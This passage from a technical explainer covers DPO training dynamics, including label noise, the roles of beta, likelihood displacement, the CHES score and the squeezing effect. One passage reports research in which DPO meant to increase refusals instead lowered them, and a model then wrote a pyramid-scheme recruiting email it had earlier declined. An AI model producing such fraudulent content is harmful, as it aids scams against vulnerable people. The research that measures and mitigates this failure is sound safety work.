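DPO also has a finite target if some of the labels contradict the others. Suppose a fraction ε of the labels are flipped at random. Correct labels raise the margin with a force of $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, and flipped labels lower it with a force of $\beta\sigma(\beta m)$. Averaged over the labels, the margin follows

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) - \varepsilon\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta m)$$

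Setting this to zero and using $\sigma(-z) = e^{-z}\sigma(z)$ gives $(1-\varepsilon)e^{-\beta m} = \varepsilon$, so the margin stops changing at

$$m^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With ε = β = 0.1, this margin is 10 × log 9 ≈ 22. At that margin, the correct labels (90% of the data) each have a weight of 0.1 and the flipped labels (10%) each have a weight of 0.9, so their effects cancel. Training raises the margin when it is below 22 and lowers it when it is above, so the balance is stable.

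This is the minimum found earlier for divided votes, where β times the margin equals the log-odds of the preference. The loss is the same whether a disagreement comes from a careless mistake or a genuine difference of opinion.

Xu and colleagues tested the formula by flipping labels in the math data. The final margin was 1,041 with clean labels, and 114, 97 and 64 with 5%, 10% and 20% of labels flipped. The formula predicts 29, 22 and 14 for the noisy runs, so it gets the order right, but the measured margins are about four to five times larger. Replacing β with β/4.4, a value fitted to the clean run, gives much closer predictions of 130, 97 and 61. The correction was β/1.9 for a larger dataset, and Xu and colleagues can't yet predict what correction a dataset will need.

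The formula warrants caution partly because it averages over labels, as though every pair had both a correct and a flipped label in the right proportions. When each pair has only one label, the balance depends on the network treating similar pairs alike, and it could fail if the network memorizes individual pairs.

IPO depends less on noise, since noise only shifts its target from $1/(2\beta)$ to $(1-2\varepsilon)/(2\beta)$. With 10% of labels flipped and β = 0.1, the target falls from 5 to 4. Developers can also give DPO a finite target without noise in the data. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, described a way to do this, called conservative DPO, in a 2023 note. It computes the loss as if each label had a probability ε of being wrong, which gives each pair the target $m^*$ directly.

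### How pairs interfere

All the pairs in a dataset share one set of weights, so a step for one pair changes the margins of others. Xu and colleagues give the rate of change of pair $j$'s margin when training uses $N$ pairs:

$$\frac{dm_j}{dt} = \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(-\beta m_i)\;\nabla_\theta m_j \cdot \nabla_\theta m_i$$

The dot product measures how much a step that raises pair $i$'s margin also raises pair $j$'s. It is positive when similar changes to the model raise both margins, such as when both chosen responses are polite and both rejected ones are rude. It can be negative when the chosen response uses a bulleted list in one pair and the rejected response uses one in the other. A pair's dot product with itself is never negative, so its own contribution to the step never lowers its margin.

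Each pair's weight scales its contribution to the update. With β = 0.1, a pair at a margin of 50 has a weight of 0.007, while a pair still at 0 has a weight of 0.5, about 75 times as much. A few unlearned pairs that conflict even slightly with a learned pair can therefore lower its margin. As that margin falls, the learned pair's weight grows again, which counteracts further decline.

Xu and colleagues looked for such reversals by tracking 50 hard math examples and counting those whose margin rose above 100 and then fell below it. Ordinary DPO had 4. They also tested variants that put less emphasis on lowering the rejected response, which their theory predicted would have fewer reversals. There were 47 at a quarter of the usual emphasis, 9 at half, and 42 at three quarters. Reversals do happen, but the theory doesn't predict when. To connect the equation to full training runs, they assume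 that the gradients of different pairs are roughly independent, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption, particularly for a dataset full of similar problems.

### The two roles of β

In the RLHF objective, β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the optimal margin for a given preference is proportional to 1/β. But β also scales the gradient. At the start of training, the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is −β/2, so halving β halves the first step under plain gradient descent.

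The two roles of β have opposite effects. In the first steps, a smaller β gives softer updates and keeps the policy closer to the reference model, but at the optimum it lets the policy move farther away. Descriptions of β sometimes confuse the two roles. *SP^2DPO* (2026), for example, describes the effect on the first steps as if it were the general effect of a smaller β.

In the equation for a single pair, a larger β makes the margin grow faster at first but more slowly later. After 1,000 units of time, the margin is 22 with β = 0.1 and only 5 with β = 0.01. After 100,000 units, it is 69 with β = 0.1 and 218 with β = 0.01. Early growth is roughly proportional to β, but the weight shrinks much sooner with the larger β. The unit of time includes the learning rate, so in this idealized setting, raising the learning rate a hundredfold has the same effect as training a hundred times longer.

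Kruzhilov tested this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, using plain stochastic gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. The average size of the first gradients was proportional to β to within about 2% over a 20-fold range. After training, the distance from the reference model was greatest at an intermediate β:

| β | KL divergence per token | Mean margin |
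|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 |

If β acted only as a price, both columns would fall steadily from top to bottom. Kruzhilov explains the peak with a simple model, in which training effectively stops once $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ drops below some threshold τ. Solving for the margin at that point gives

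$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\Big)$$

If β is below 2τ, the gradient starts below the threshold τ and the policy barely changes. The margin is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ and declines at larger β. The predicted curve matches the shape of the results, but Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same runs, so the match isn't an independent test. The threshold also reflects the learning rate and the length of training, so a higher learning rate would move the peak to a smaller β.

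Most developers don't see this peak because they use AdamW or a similar optimizer. AdamW divides each update by a running average of the gradient's size, which cancels a constant factor such as β. The cancellation fails only when the gradients are so small that the tiny constant AdamW adds to prevent division by zero outweighs this average. Kruzhilov estimates that this began at a β of roughly $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ in two early training runs, far below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. In runs with AdamW, the policy clearly learned at β = 0.001 but stayed close to the reference model when β was $10^{-6}$ or less. For ordinary settings, the usual reading of β as the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model is therefore a reasonable guide.

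Kruzhilov points out that the β in the loss is the weight on the KL penalty divided by the amount of noise in annotators' choices. The usual derivation sets the noise to one. Preference data can't separate the two quantities, so doubling the weight has the same effect on the loss as halving the noise.

### Choosing β, the learning rate and the training length

With one-sided labels, the loss has no optimum to stop at, so how far the policy moves depends partly on the learning rate and the number of steps. In the late phase of the single-pair equation, doubling the length of training adds about 7 to the margin when β = 0.1 and about 69 when β = 0.01. The original DPO experiments used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ by default, but β = 0.5 for summarization. Rafailov and colleagues did not tune β much and noted that their summarization results might understate what DPO could do.

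The loss is a poor guide for choosing among these settings because it depends only on the product of β and the margin. A loss of 0.313 corresponds to a margin of 10 when β = 0.1 and to a margin of 100 when β = 0.01.

Kruzhilov shows how misleading this can be by comparing two sets of runs on the UltraFeedback dataset, again using plain gradient descent. One used β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and the other used β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Because the product of β and the learning rate was the same, the margins started growing at the same speed. But with the smaller β, the weight shrank more slowly and the policy moved farther. After six passes through the data, the validation losses were nearly equal, at 0.521 and 0.522, but the KL divergence per token was 0.81 with the smaller β and 0.28 with the larger. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares responses,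 the win rates differed by about 14 percentage points.

The losses do not always match. In a similar comparison on another dataset, HH-RLHF, the loss curves separated, and the KL divergences still differed by a factor of about two to three.

Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant so that it starts at zero. This doesn't move the minimum, but β no longer scales the gradient, and loss values become easier to compare between runs. The change makes tuning clearer but doesn't improve the method itself. With the learning rate adjusted to match, eight pairs of runs showed no statistically significant difference on benchmarks.

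Good settings for one model or dataset may not suit another. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik (2026) trained models of several sizes from one family on a dense grid of settings, including β and the learning rate. The best learning rate changed with model size, and the best settings for one dataset did not carry over to others. The settings with the lowest validation loss were only weakly related to those with the best benchmark scores. Checkpoints from partway through a run were more useful, and Mahadik recommends them as a low-compute way to speed up the search.

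## Why can the preferred response become less likely?

In early 2024, several groups reported that DPO often makes the chosen responses less likely while the loss is falling. Their papers include *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024), *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) and *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024). Later that year, Razin, Malladi and colleagues named the problem likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses in the dataset. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on it.

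The loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected responses, so it can decrease by the same amount whether the preferred response becomes more or less likely. This makes a fall possible but doesn't explain why it happens.

### When the chosen response has to gain

Suppose the dataset has one pair, each response is a single token, and training adjusts a separate logit for every token. The DPO step raises the chosen token's logit, lowers the rejected token's logit by the same amount, and leaves the others unchanged. The chosen token's logit rises relative to every other logit, so its probability must rise, whatever the step size. In the earlier example with three responses, C's probability rose from 0.200 to 0.353.

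For very small steps, let $c = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ be the strength of the update, and let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be the two tokens' probabilities. The chosen log-probability then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\ell_\theta(y_w)}{dt} = c\,(1 - p_w + p_l)$$

which is never negative, because $p_w$ is at most 1.

The same holds for longer responses if every possible beginning of a response has its own free logits. The gradients cancel on any opening tokens that the two responses share. At the first token where they differ, the step is the one just described. After that, training only raises the probabilities of the chosen response's remaining tokens. So with a single pair, the chosen response can become less likely only if there are shared parameters, meaning weights that affect several logits at once.

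With many pairs, a preferred response can become less likely even with free logits, because the same response can win some comparisons and lose others. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a small step raises a response's likelihood if its true chance of winning a comparison is higher than the chance implied by the current model. Before training, the implied chance is 50%. A response that wins 40% of its comparisons therefore becomes less likely, even though it is the chosen response in those 40%.

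### The condition for a fall

In a real network, write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the shared weights. A small step on one pair changes the two log-probabilities at the rates

$$\frac{d\,\ell_\theta(y_w)}{dt} = c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \frac{d\,\ell_\theta(y_l)}{dt} = c\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

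The chosen response becomes less likely when $g_w \cdot g_l$ is greater than $\|g_w\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer. Suppose a model has two weights, with $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$. The chosen log-probability changes at a rate of $c(1 - 2) = -c$, and the rejected one at $c(2 - 5) = -3c$. Both responses become less likely, but the margin between them grows.

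If the two responses are identical, their gradients cancel and the pair doesn't change the model. Pairs that are similar but not identical are riskier, and preference datasets contain many of them. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from UltraFeedback. In one pair, both responses are the single word "Female." In another, the chosen response differs from the rejected one mainly by calling Dan "the protagonist" in a sentence about getting a coke from a cooler.

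Yang and colleagues also computed gradients for a Llama 3-8B model after SFT. The dot product $g_w \cdot g_l$ was positive in 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs. A pair's own gradient can lower the chosen response's log-probability only if this dot product is positive, but a positive value does not guarantee a fall, so at most 71.4% of the pairs would have this effect. A pair's own gradient lowered the rejected response's log-probability in 81.7% of cases, and raised the log-probability of both responses in up to 18.3%.

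### How "No over Never" can favor "Yes"

Razin and colleagues trace the overlap between gradients to the structure of the model's last layer. The rest of the network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, called the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $W_z$, called its unembedding, and its logit is the dot product $W_z \cdot h$. To simplify the math, they assume that training adjusts every hidden embedding directly, along with the unembeddings, in infinitely small steps.

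For a single pair of one-token responses, their Theorem 4 can be rearranged as

$$\frac{d\,\ell_\theta(y_w)}{dt} = c\,\Big[(W_w - \bar W)\cdot(W_w - W_l) + (1 - p_w + p_l)\,\|h\|^2\Big]$$

where $\bar W$ is the average unembedding, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities.

The second term comes from training the unembeddings. It equals the free-logit result multiplied by $\|h\|^2$, so it can't be negative. If the hidden embedding stayed fixed, the chosen token could not become less likely. Razin and colleagues therefore argue that the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland (2024) derived with a fixed embedding, can't fully explain displacement.

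The first term comes from training the hidden embedding, and it can be negative. The step moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, which changes the logit of every token $z$ in proportion to $W_z \cdot (W_w - W_l)$. The logit of a third token can therefore increase more than that of the chosen token.

A toy model with three tokens and two-dimensional vectors shows how the preferred response can become less likely. Let the hidden state be $h = (2.08, 4.16)$, and suppose "No" is the preferred response and "Never" the rejected one. The unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never" is $(1, 0)$. With β = 1, a step of size one adds half of this difference to $h$.

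| Token | Unembedding | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (2, −1) | 0.10 | +1.0 | 0.34 |
| No | (−1, 1) | 0.80 | −0.5 | 0.61 |
| Never | (−2, 1) | 0.10 | −1.0 | 0.05 |

The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474 because "No" has gained on "Never", but "Yes" has gained much more. The first coordinate in this toy model runs from negative to affirmative. Since "No" is a milder negative than "Never", moving from "Never" toward "No" also means moving toward "Yes".

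This step left the unembeddings fixed. Training them at the same rate would have made "No" more likely, because $h$ is long enough for the second term to outweigh the first. If the unembeddings were three times as long and $h$ a third as long, the starting probabilities would be the same, but "No" would become less likely even with both $h$ and the unembeddings trained. The outcome therefore depends on the lengths of these vectors as well as on what the words mean.

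Theorem 1 in the same paper shows that the preferred response's probability falls more when the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens are closely aligned, and when likely tokens have unembeddings that align with $W_w - W_l$. By Theorem 2, alignment with $W_w - W_l$ also determines which other tokens gain the most log-probability.

The researchers also split $W_w - W_l$ into a part parallel to the chosen token's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the parallel part had length 0.16 and the perpendicular part had length 3.14. The perpendicular part was longer for all six combinations of model and token pair. Tokens can therefore gain probability from the step without having much in common with the chosen token, which helps explain how an answer with the opposite meaning can become more likely.

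### Experiments with one prompt and one token

To test this, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether a statement is something the model would say. They first ran SFT on 1,000 such prompts with one-word answers, then 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt. They repeated this for ten random prompts and dropped any run in which the loss rose at some step. In every remaining run, the chosen token became less likely at some point.

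| Model | Preference | Average fall in the chosen token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 |

When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose within five steps in all eight retained runs, by 0.40 on average. By step 25, "Yes" was no longer among the three tokens with the largest gains, and a version of "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90. After 100 steps, " no" and " No" together had gained about 0.84, so the shift to the opposite meaning was brief and the lasting change was mostly in how "no" was spelled.

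The table also shows the largest fall between any two steps, which can differ from the change over the whole run. In a version without SFT, Llama-3-8B's probability for "Sure" dropped from 0.99 to nearly zero as " certain" became the most likely. By step 100, "Sure" was the most likely again.

Even so, these experiments show that several proposed causes of displacement aren't necessary. Tajwar and colleagues had pointed to limited model capacity and to many training examples, Pal and colleagues to multi-token responses that differ by only a few edits, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues to the SFT stage. Displacement occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one example with one-token responses, and it also occurred without SFT. It occurred with IPO too, although the preferred response's likelihood often fell less, so a finite target for the margin doesn't prevent it.

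Training on additional examples can still make the preferred response less likely. Razin and colleagues prove that one example can lower the probability of another's preferred token if that token is the first example's rejected response, and that this can also happen when the two examples have no tokens in common. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never" for one prompt, and "Yes" is preferred to "Sure" for another. If the prompts have similar hidden embeddings, training on the second pair also makes "Yes" more likely on the first prompt. If "Yes" was already more likely than "Sure" on that prompt, "No" becomes less likely.

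### Longer responses and the CHES score

For responses of many tokens, the overlap also depends on the hidden embeddings at each position. Write $h^w_k$ for the hidden embedding from which the model predicts token $k$ of the chosen response, and $h^l_k$ for the same in the rejected response. Razin and colleagues' Theorem 6 adds these terms to the rate at which the chosen log-probability changes (again multiplied by $c$):

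$$-\sum_{k,k'} \alpha^-_{k,k'}\; h^w_k \cdot h^l_{k'} \;+\; \sum_{k,k'} \alpha^+_{k,k'}\; h^w_k \cdot h^w_{k'}$$

Each coefficient measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at two positions. The error at a position is a vector with 1 for the actual token and 0 for the others, minus the predicted probabilities. The coefficient is the dot product of the two errors and lies between −2 and 2.

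Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and both responses end with the same one. The model gives this token a probability of 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.5 in the rejected one. The errors are $(0.1, -0.1)$ and $(0.5, -0.5)$, so $\alpha^- = 0.10$ and $\alpha^+ = 0.02$. If the hidden embeddings are similar, with dot products all about 1, the final token's log-probability in the chosen response changes at a rate of about $0.02 - 0.10 = -0.08$. The rejected response has the larger effect because the model gave the token a lower probability there, and the similar embeddings mean that lowering the token's probability in the rejected response also lowers it in the chosen one.

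Across three models and two datasets, an average of more than 69% of the coefficients were positive. Razin and colleagues therefore set them all to 1, which leaves a simple measure they call the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2, \qquad H_w = \sum_k h^w_k, \quad H_l = \sum_k h^l_k$$

This has the same form as the condition for a fall, $g_w \cdot g_l > \|g_w\|^2$, with sums of hidden embeddings in place of gradients. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the dataset and no training. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's likelihood.

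The score is sensitive to response length. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, a pair with $n_w$ chosen and $n_l$ rejected tokens would score $n_w(n_l - n_w)$. That is 10,000 for a 100-token chosen response and a 200-token rejected one, and −20,000 with the lengths swapped. Real embeddings aren't identical, but length has a similar effect because their dot products are mostly positive. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the dot products between embeddings from the two responses in UltraFeedback pairs were positive. One of the lowest-scoring pairs had a 508-token crab bisque recipe as the chosen response and a 16-token rejected response with no recipe.

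### Does the score predict displacement?

Razin and colleagues ranked 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs by CHES score and took five groups of 512 pairs, centered on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They trained a separate copy of the model on each group with DPO. In every model they tested, the groups ranked in exactly the same order by score as by displacement. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell sharply for groups with high scores and rose for groups with low scores. Human-labeled pairs from another dataset, AlpacaFarm, gave similar results.

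Two other measures of similarity failed: edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had linked to displacement, and the dot product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings. The chosen log-probability rose in almost all the groups selected by these measures. However, the test doesn't compare the score with the difference in length alone, so part of the score's success may come from separating pairs with long rejected responses from pairs with short ones.

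The increases in most of the comparison groups also show that displacement isn't inevitable. These runs lasted only 16 updates each, however, and the direction can change in longer runs. *ACPO* (2026) tracked implicit rewards during standard DPO training of a model that handles both images and text. The chosen reward rose at first, then declined markedly after step 1,000.

### Why some fall is expected

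A separate argument predicts a fall without reference to embeddings. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) attribute declining implicit rewards to the choice of reference model. The connection follows from the definition of KL divergence given in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For responses sampled from the reference model, the average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

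This KL divergence takes the two distributions in the opposite order from the RLHF penalty, but it still can't be negative. So once the policy differs from the reference model, the log-probability of the reference model's own responses must fall on average. In the example with responses A, B and C, the optimal policy's log-ratios average −0.327 when weighted by the reference probabilities.

Whether this applies to chosen responses depends on where they come from. Let $\mu_w$ be the distribution that produced them. The same definition gives

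$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu_w}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\mu_w \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\mu_w \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

The first term on the right measures how badly the reference model fits the chosen responses, and it is the most that their average log-probability can rise. If SFT on the chosen responses has made the fit perfect, this term is zero, and any change in the policy's distribution over responses lowers the average. If the chosen responses come from a much stronger model that the reference doesn't imitate well, the average has room to rise. How much the average falls should therefore depend on the SFT starting point. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of DPO's gradients that also found a strong dependence on this starting point.

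These averages are over fresh responses from the same source. The model can partly memorize its training responses, and one with a log-probability of −45 could in principle gain nearly 45, so held-out data are a better test of the KL argument. Yang, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback after SFT and found that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected responses fell on the test set. This is consistent with the KL argument, but overlapping gradients could also have caused it.

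The constraint is weaker when both responses in each pair come from the reference model and annotators then pick one. In that case, the identity fixes only the average over chosen and rejected responses together. If $M$ is the average margin, the average log-ratio of the chosen responses is

$$\frac{M}{2} - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

The chosen responses become more likely on average if half the margin exceeds the KL divergence, and less likely otherwise. Suppose the pairs in the A, B and C example are independent samples from the reference model, with Bradley–Terry labels. At the optimal policy for the RLHF objective, $M$ is 0.499, so the chosen log-ratio averages 0.249 − 0.327 = −0.078. Even this policy makes the chosen responses slightly less likely on average. A is a poor answer, but the reference model produces it so often that it is frequently the chosen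 response, including in pairs where both answers are A.

A modest fall in the average is therefore compatible with DPO working as intended. The argument doesn't establish how large the fall should be, and it doesn't explain the single-prompt experiments, in which training nearly eliminated a specific preferred token.

### Harmless and harmful displacement

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. A shift from "Yes" to " Yes", which differs only by a leading space, is benign. A long answer has many good paraphrases, so one wording can become far less likely while the model remains just as likely to give a good answer. Since DPO has improved instruction following in many models, they suspect that displacement is often benign in instruction-following tasks.

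Some researchers are more concerned about mathematics and reasoning, where several groups found that DPO lowered benchmark scores. They argue that almost any drop in the preferred response's probability is harmful when only a few responses are correct. This is convincing for short answers, but less so for full solutions, which can reach the right result in many different wordings.

DPO can also do harm when both responses in a pair are good. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) gives an example in which the chosen response scored 0.95 and the rejected one 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. After DPO, the model's answers to the prompt were verbose and scored poorly. This single example is little evidence of how common the problem is.

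The clearest evidence of harm comes from an experiment in which Razin and colleagues tried to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. They took about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, and each model generated two responses to each prompt. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal was preferred over a non-refusal. If both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose the preferred one. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals.

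One pass of DPO, meant to increase refusals, reduced them instead. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals also dropped on the test prompts. In one case, Llama had twice declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after training on those two refusals. Picking the winner at random when both responses were of the same type gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals wasn't the cause. The learning rate may have contributed to the size of the drop, since the researchers chose the highest of five values at which the loss still ended below its starting point.

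They then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting the score for length. Training on this small subset raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals fall again. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have high scores, so the filter mostly removed pairs that gave the model no information about whether to refuse. Keeping only the pairs with one response of each type might have a similar effect without the score. One pass over 5% of the data is also much less training, which could partly explain why the refusal rate didn't fall, though not why it rose.

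The researchers compared filtering with adding an SFT term to the loss and with training on human-labeled pairs that each had one refusal and one non-refusal. They also measured how the average log-probability of the chosen responses changed.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
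| DPO on human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

Filtering reduced displacement but didn't stop it. A fall of 27.7 in log-probability makes a response about a trillion times less likely, yet the filtered models refused more often than before. They also refused more often than the models trained with the SFT term, whose chosen responses had become more likely. The probability of particular refusals is evidently a poor guide to how often a model refuses, because the model can also refuse in other words.

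Papers such as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still use this experiment to illustrate the danger. Razin and colleagues don't claim that such failures are universal, and their largest model had 8 billion parameters. Later reports confirm that chosen responses often become less likely, but a falling log-probability alone doesn't show that a model behaves worse.

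## Where does the lost probability go?

When both responses in a pair become less likely, other responses must become more likely, because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) tracked 14 kinds of response during training, including paraphrases, unrelated answers and scrambled text. They found that DPO lowered the probability of all of them. They argue that the missing probability goes to whichever token was already most likely at each position.

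### How a step on one example changes another

Their analysis begins with a single gradient step on one example, $x_u$, and calculates how the predictions for another example, $x_o$, change. If the output is one token, the log-probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\; A(x_o)\; K(x_o, x_u)\; G(x_u)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The three factors are easiest to follow from right to left.

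$G$ is the loss signal, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. In SFT, it equals the predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the next token after "The soup needs more": "salt" 0.70, "pepper" 0.20, "lemon" 0.09 and "gravel" 0.01. If the training example has "pepper", the signal is (0.70, −0.80, 0.09, 0.01). The minus sign in the formula flips the sign of each entry, so the logit of "pepper" rises and the other three fall.

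$K$ measures the similarity between the two examples, using dot products between the gradients of their logits. If these dot products are large, a step on one example strongly affects the other. In Ren and Sutherland's example, training a network to label a handwritten 4 correctly also makes it more likely to label a 9 as a 4, because the two digits look alike.

$A$ depends only on the current predictions for $x_o$. It converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the probability-weighted average change. If each logit in the soup example moves freely, a small step on "pepper" lowers the logit of "salt" by 0.70 units, that of "lemon" by 0.09 and the weighted average by 0.34. "Lemon" becomes more likely because its logit falls by less than the average.

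For longer responses, the example at each position includes the prompt and all the preceding tokens, and the effects of all positions add up. DPO has one such sum for the chosen response and another, with the opposite sign, for the rejected one, both multiplied by the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$.

To apply the formula over a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative strength of the similarities stays fairly stable. Calculating $K$ for a language model takes too much computation, so they checked this assumption with a lower bound on the size of $K$.

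### The squeezing effect in four tokens

Suppose "gravel" is a rejected token and training takes a step of size one to lower its log-probability. The step lowers the logit of "gravel" by 0.99 and raises every other logit by that token's probability, which is 0.70 for "salt", 0.20 for "pepper" and 0.09 for "lemon". The softmax then gives the probabilities in the third column.

| Token | Before | Lower "gravel" | Lower "salt" | Raise "pepper" and lower "gravel" |
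|---|---|---|---|---|
| salt | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.595 | 0.523 |
| pepper | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.280 | 0.407 |
| lemon | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.067 |
| gravel | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.003 |

The probability of "salt" rose by 0.103. "Gravel" had almost no probability to lose, and about 92% of the gain came from "pepper" and "lemon", which the step did not target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

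Discouraging "gravel" also lowers the probability of "pepper". An SFT step on "gravel" would lower the logit of "salt" the most, because "salt" has the highest probability, so "pepper" and "lemon" would become more likely relative to "salt". A step against "gravel" does the reverse. It raises the logit of "salt" the most, so "pepper" and "lemon" become less likely relative to "salt".

For a very small step against token $l$, another token $i$ becomes more likely exactly when

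$$p_i + p_l > \sum_j p_j^2$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.538. "Salt" gains probability because its 0.71 is above that value, while "pepper" (0.21) and "lemon" (0.10) are below it and lose probability. If all tokens start out equally likely, every token except the rejected one gains. As the distribution becomes more concentrated, the sum of squared probabilities approaches one, and eventually only the top token gains.

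The condition is easier to meet when the rejected token has a high probability. In the fourth column, training lowers the probability of "salt" instead, and all three alternatives become more likely. Ren and Sutherland therefore expect more squeezing with off-policy data, because a rejected response from another model is more likely to contain tokens that the current model would rarely produce.

"Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning" proves that, for a softmax classifier with fixed features, training against a rejected token always makes that token less likely and the most likely of the remaining tokens more likely. Whether the other tokens gain or lose probability depends on the distribution. In a simulation with 50 classes, lowering a class whose probability was about $10^{-5}$ made the top class rise sharply and all the others fall, including several that had been fairly likely.

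A step of size one is much larger than a typical DPO step. With β = 0.1, the DPO weight is 0.05 at the start, and the learning rate scales it down further. But the direction is the same for smaller steps, and a training run takes many of them.

### Why the two pushes don't cancel

DPO also pushes up the chosen response, which can offset the squeezing, as it does in the last column of the table. As in the previous section's single-token case, the side effects of the upward and downward pushes cancel, so only the logits of "pepper" and "gravel" change and "salt" becomes less likely.

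The side effects cancel exactly only when both tokens follow the same text. Suppose the chosen response is "Add some pepper" and the rejected one is "Try some gravel". The first tokens, "Add" and "Try", both follow the prompt, so their side effects cancel. But the model predicts "pepper" after "Add some" and "gravel" after "Try some", and each of these contexts has its own logits. After "Try some", training lowers "gravel" but doesn't raise "pepper" to offset the side effects. If "salt" is the most likely token in that context, it gains probability.

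If each context had its own independent logits, the side effects of pushing down the rejected response would stay in that response's contexts. In a real network, contexts share weights, so the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one both affect other contexts, including those of the chosen response. The side effects cancel in such a context only if both pushes affect it equally strongly and come from contexts where the model makes similar predictions.

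Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, summarizes the asymmetry as "Positive Gradients Scatter, Negative Unite". Upward pushes raise the probability of many different tokens, whereas downward pushes on unlikely tokens tend to raise the same high-probability tokens, so their side effects accumulate. He checked this in a 2-gram model, which predicts each token from the one before it. *SPS* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, extends the squeezing argument to whole sequences by treating them as options in a single softmax. This is a useful analogy, but language models have a separate softmax at each position.

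### Experiments with Pythia and Qwen1.5

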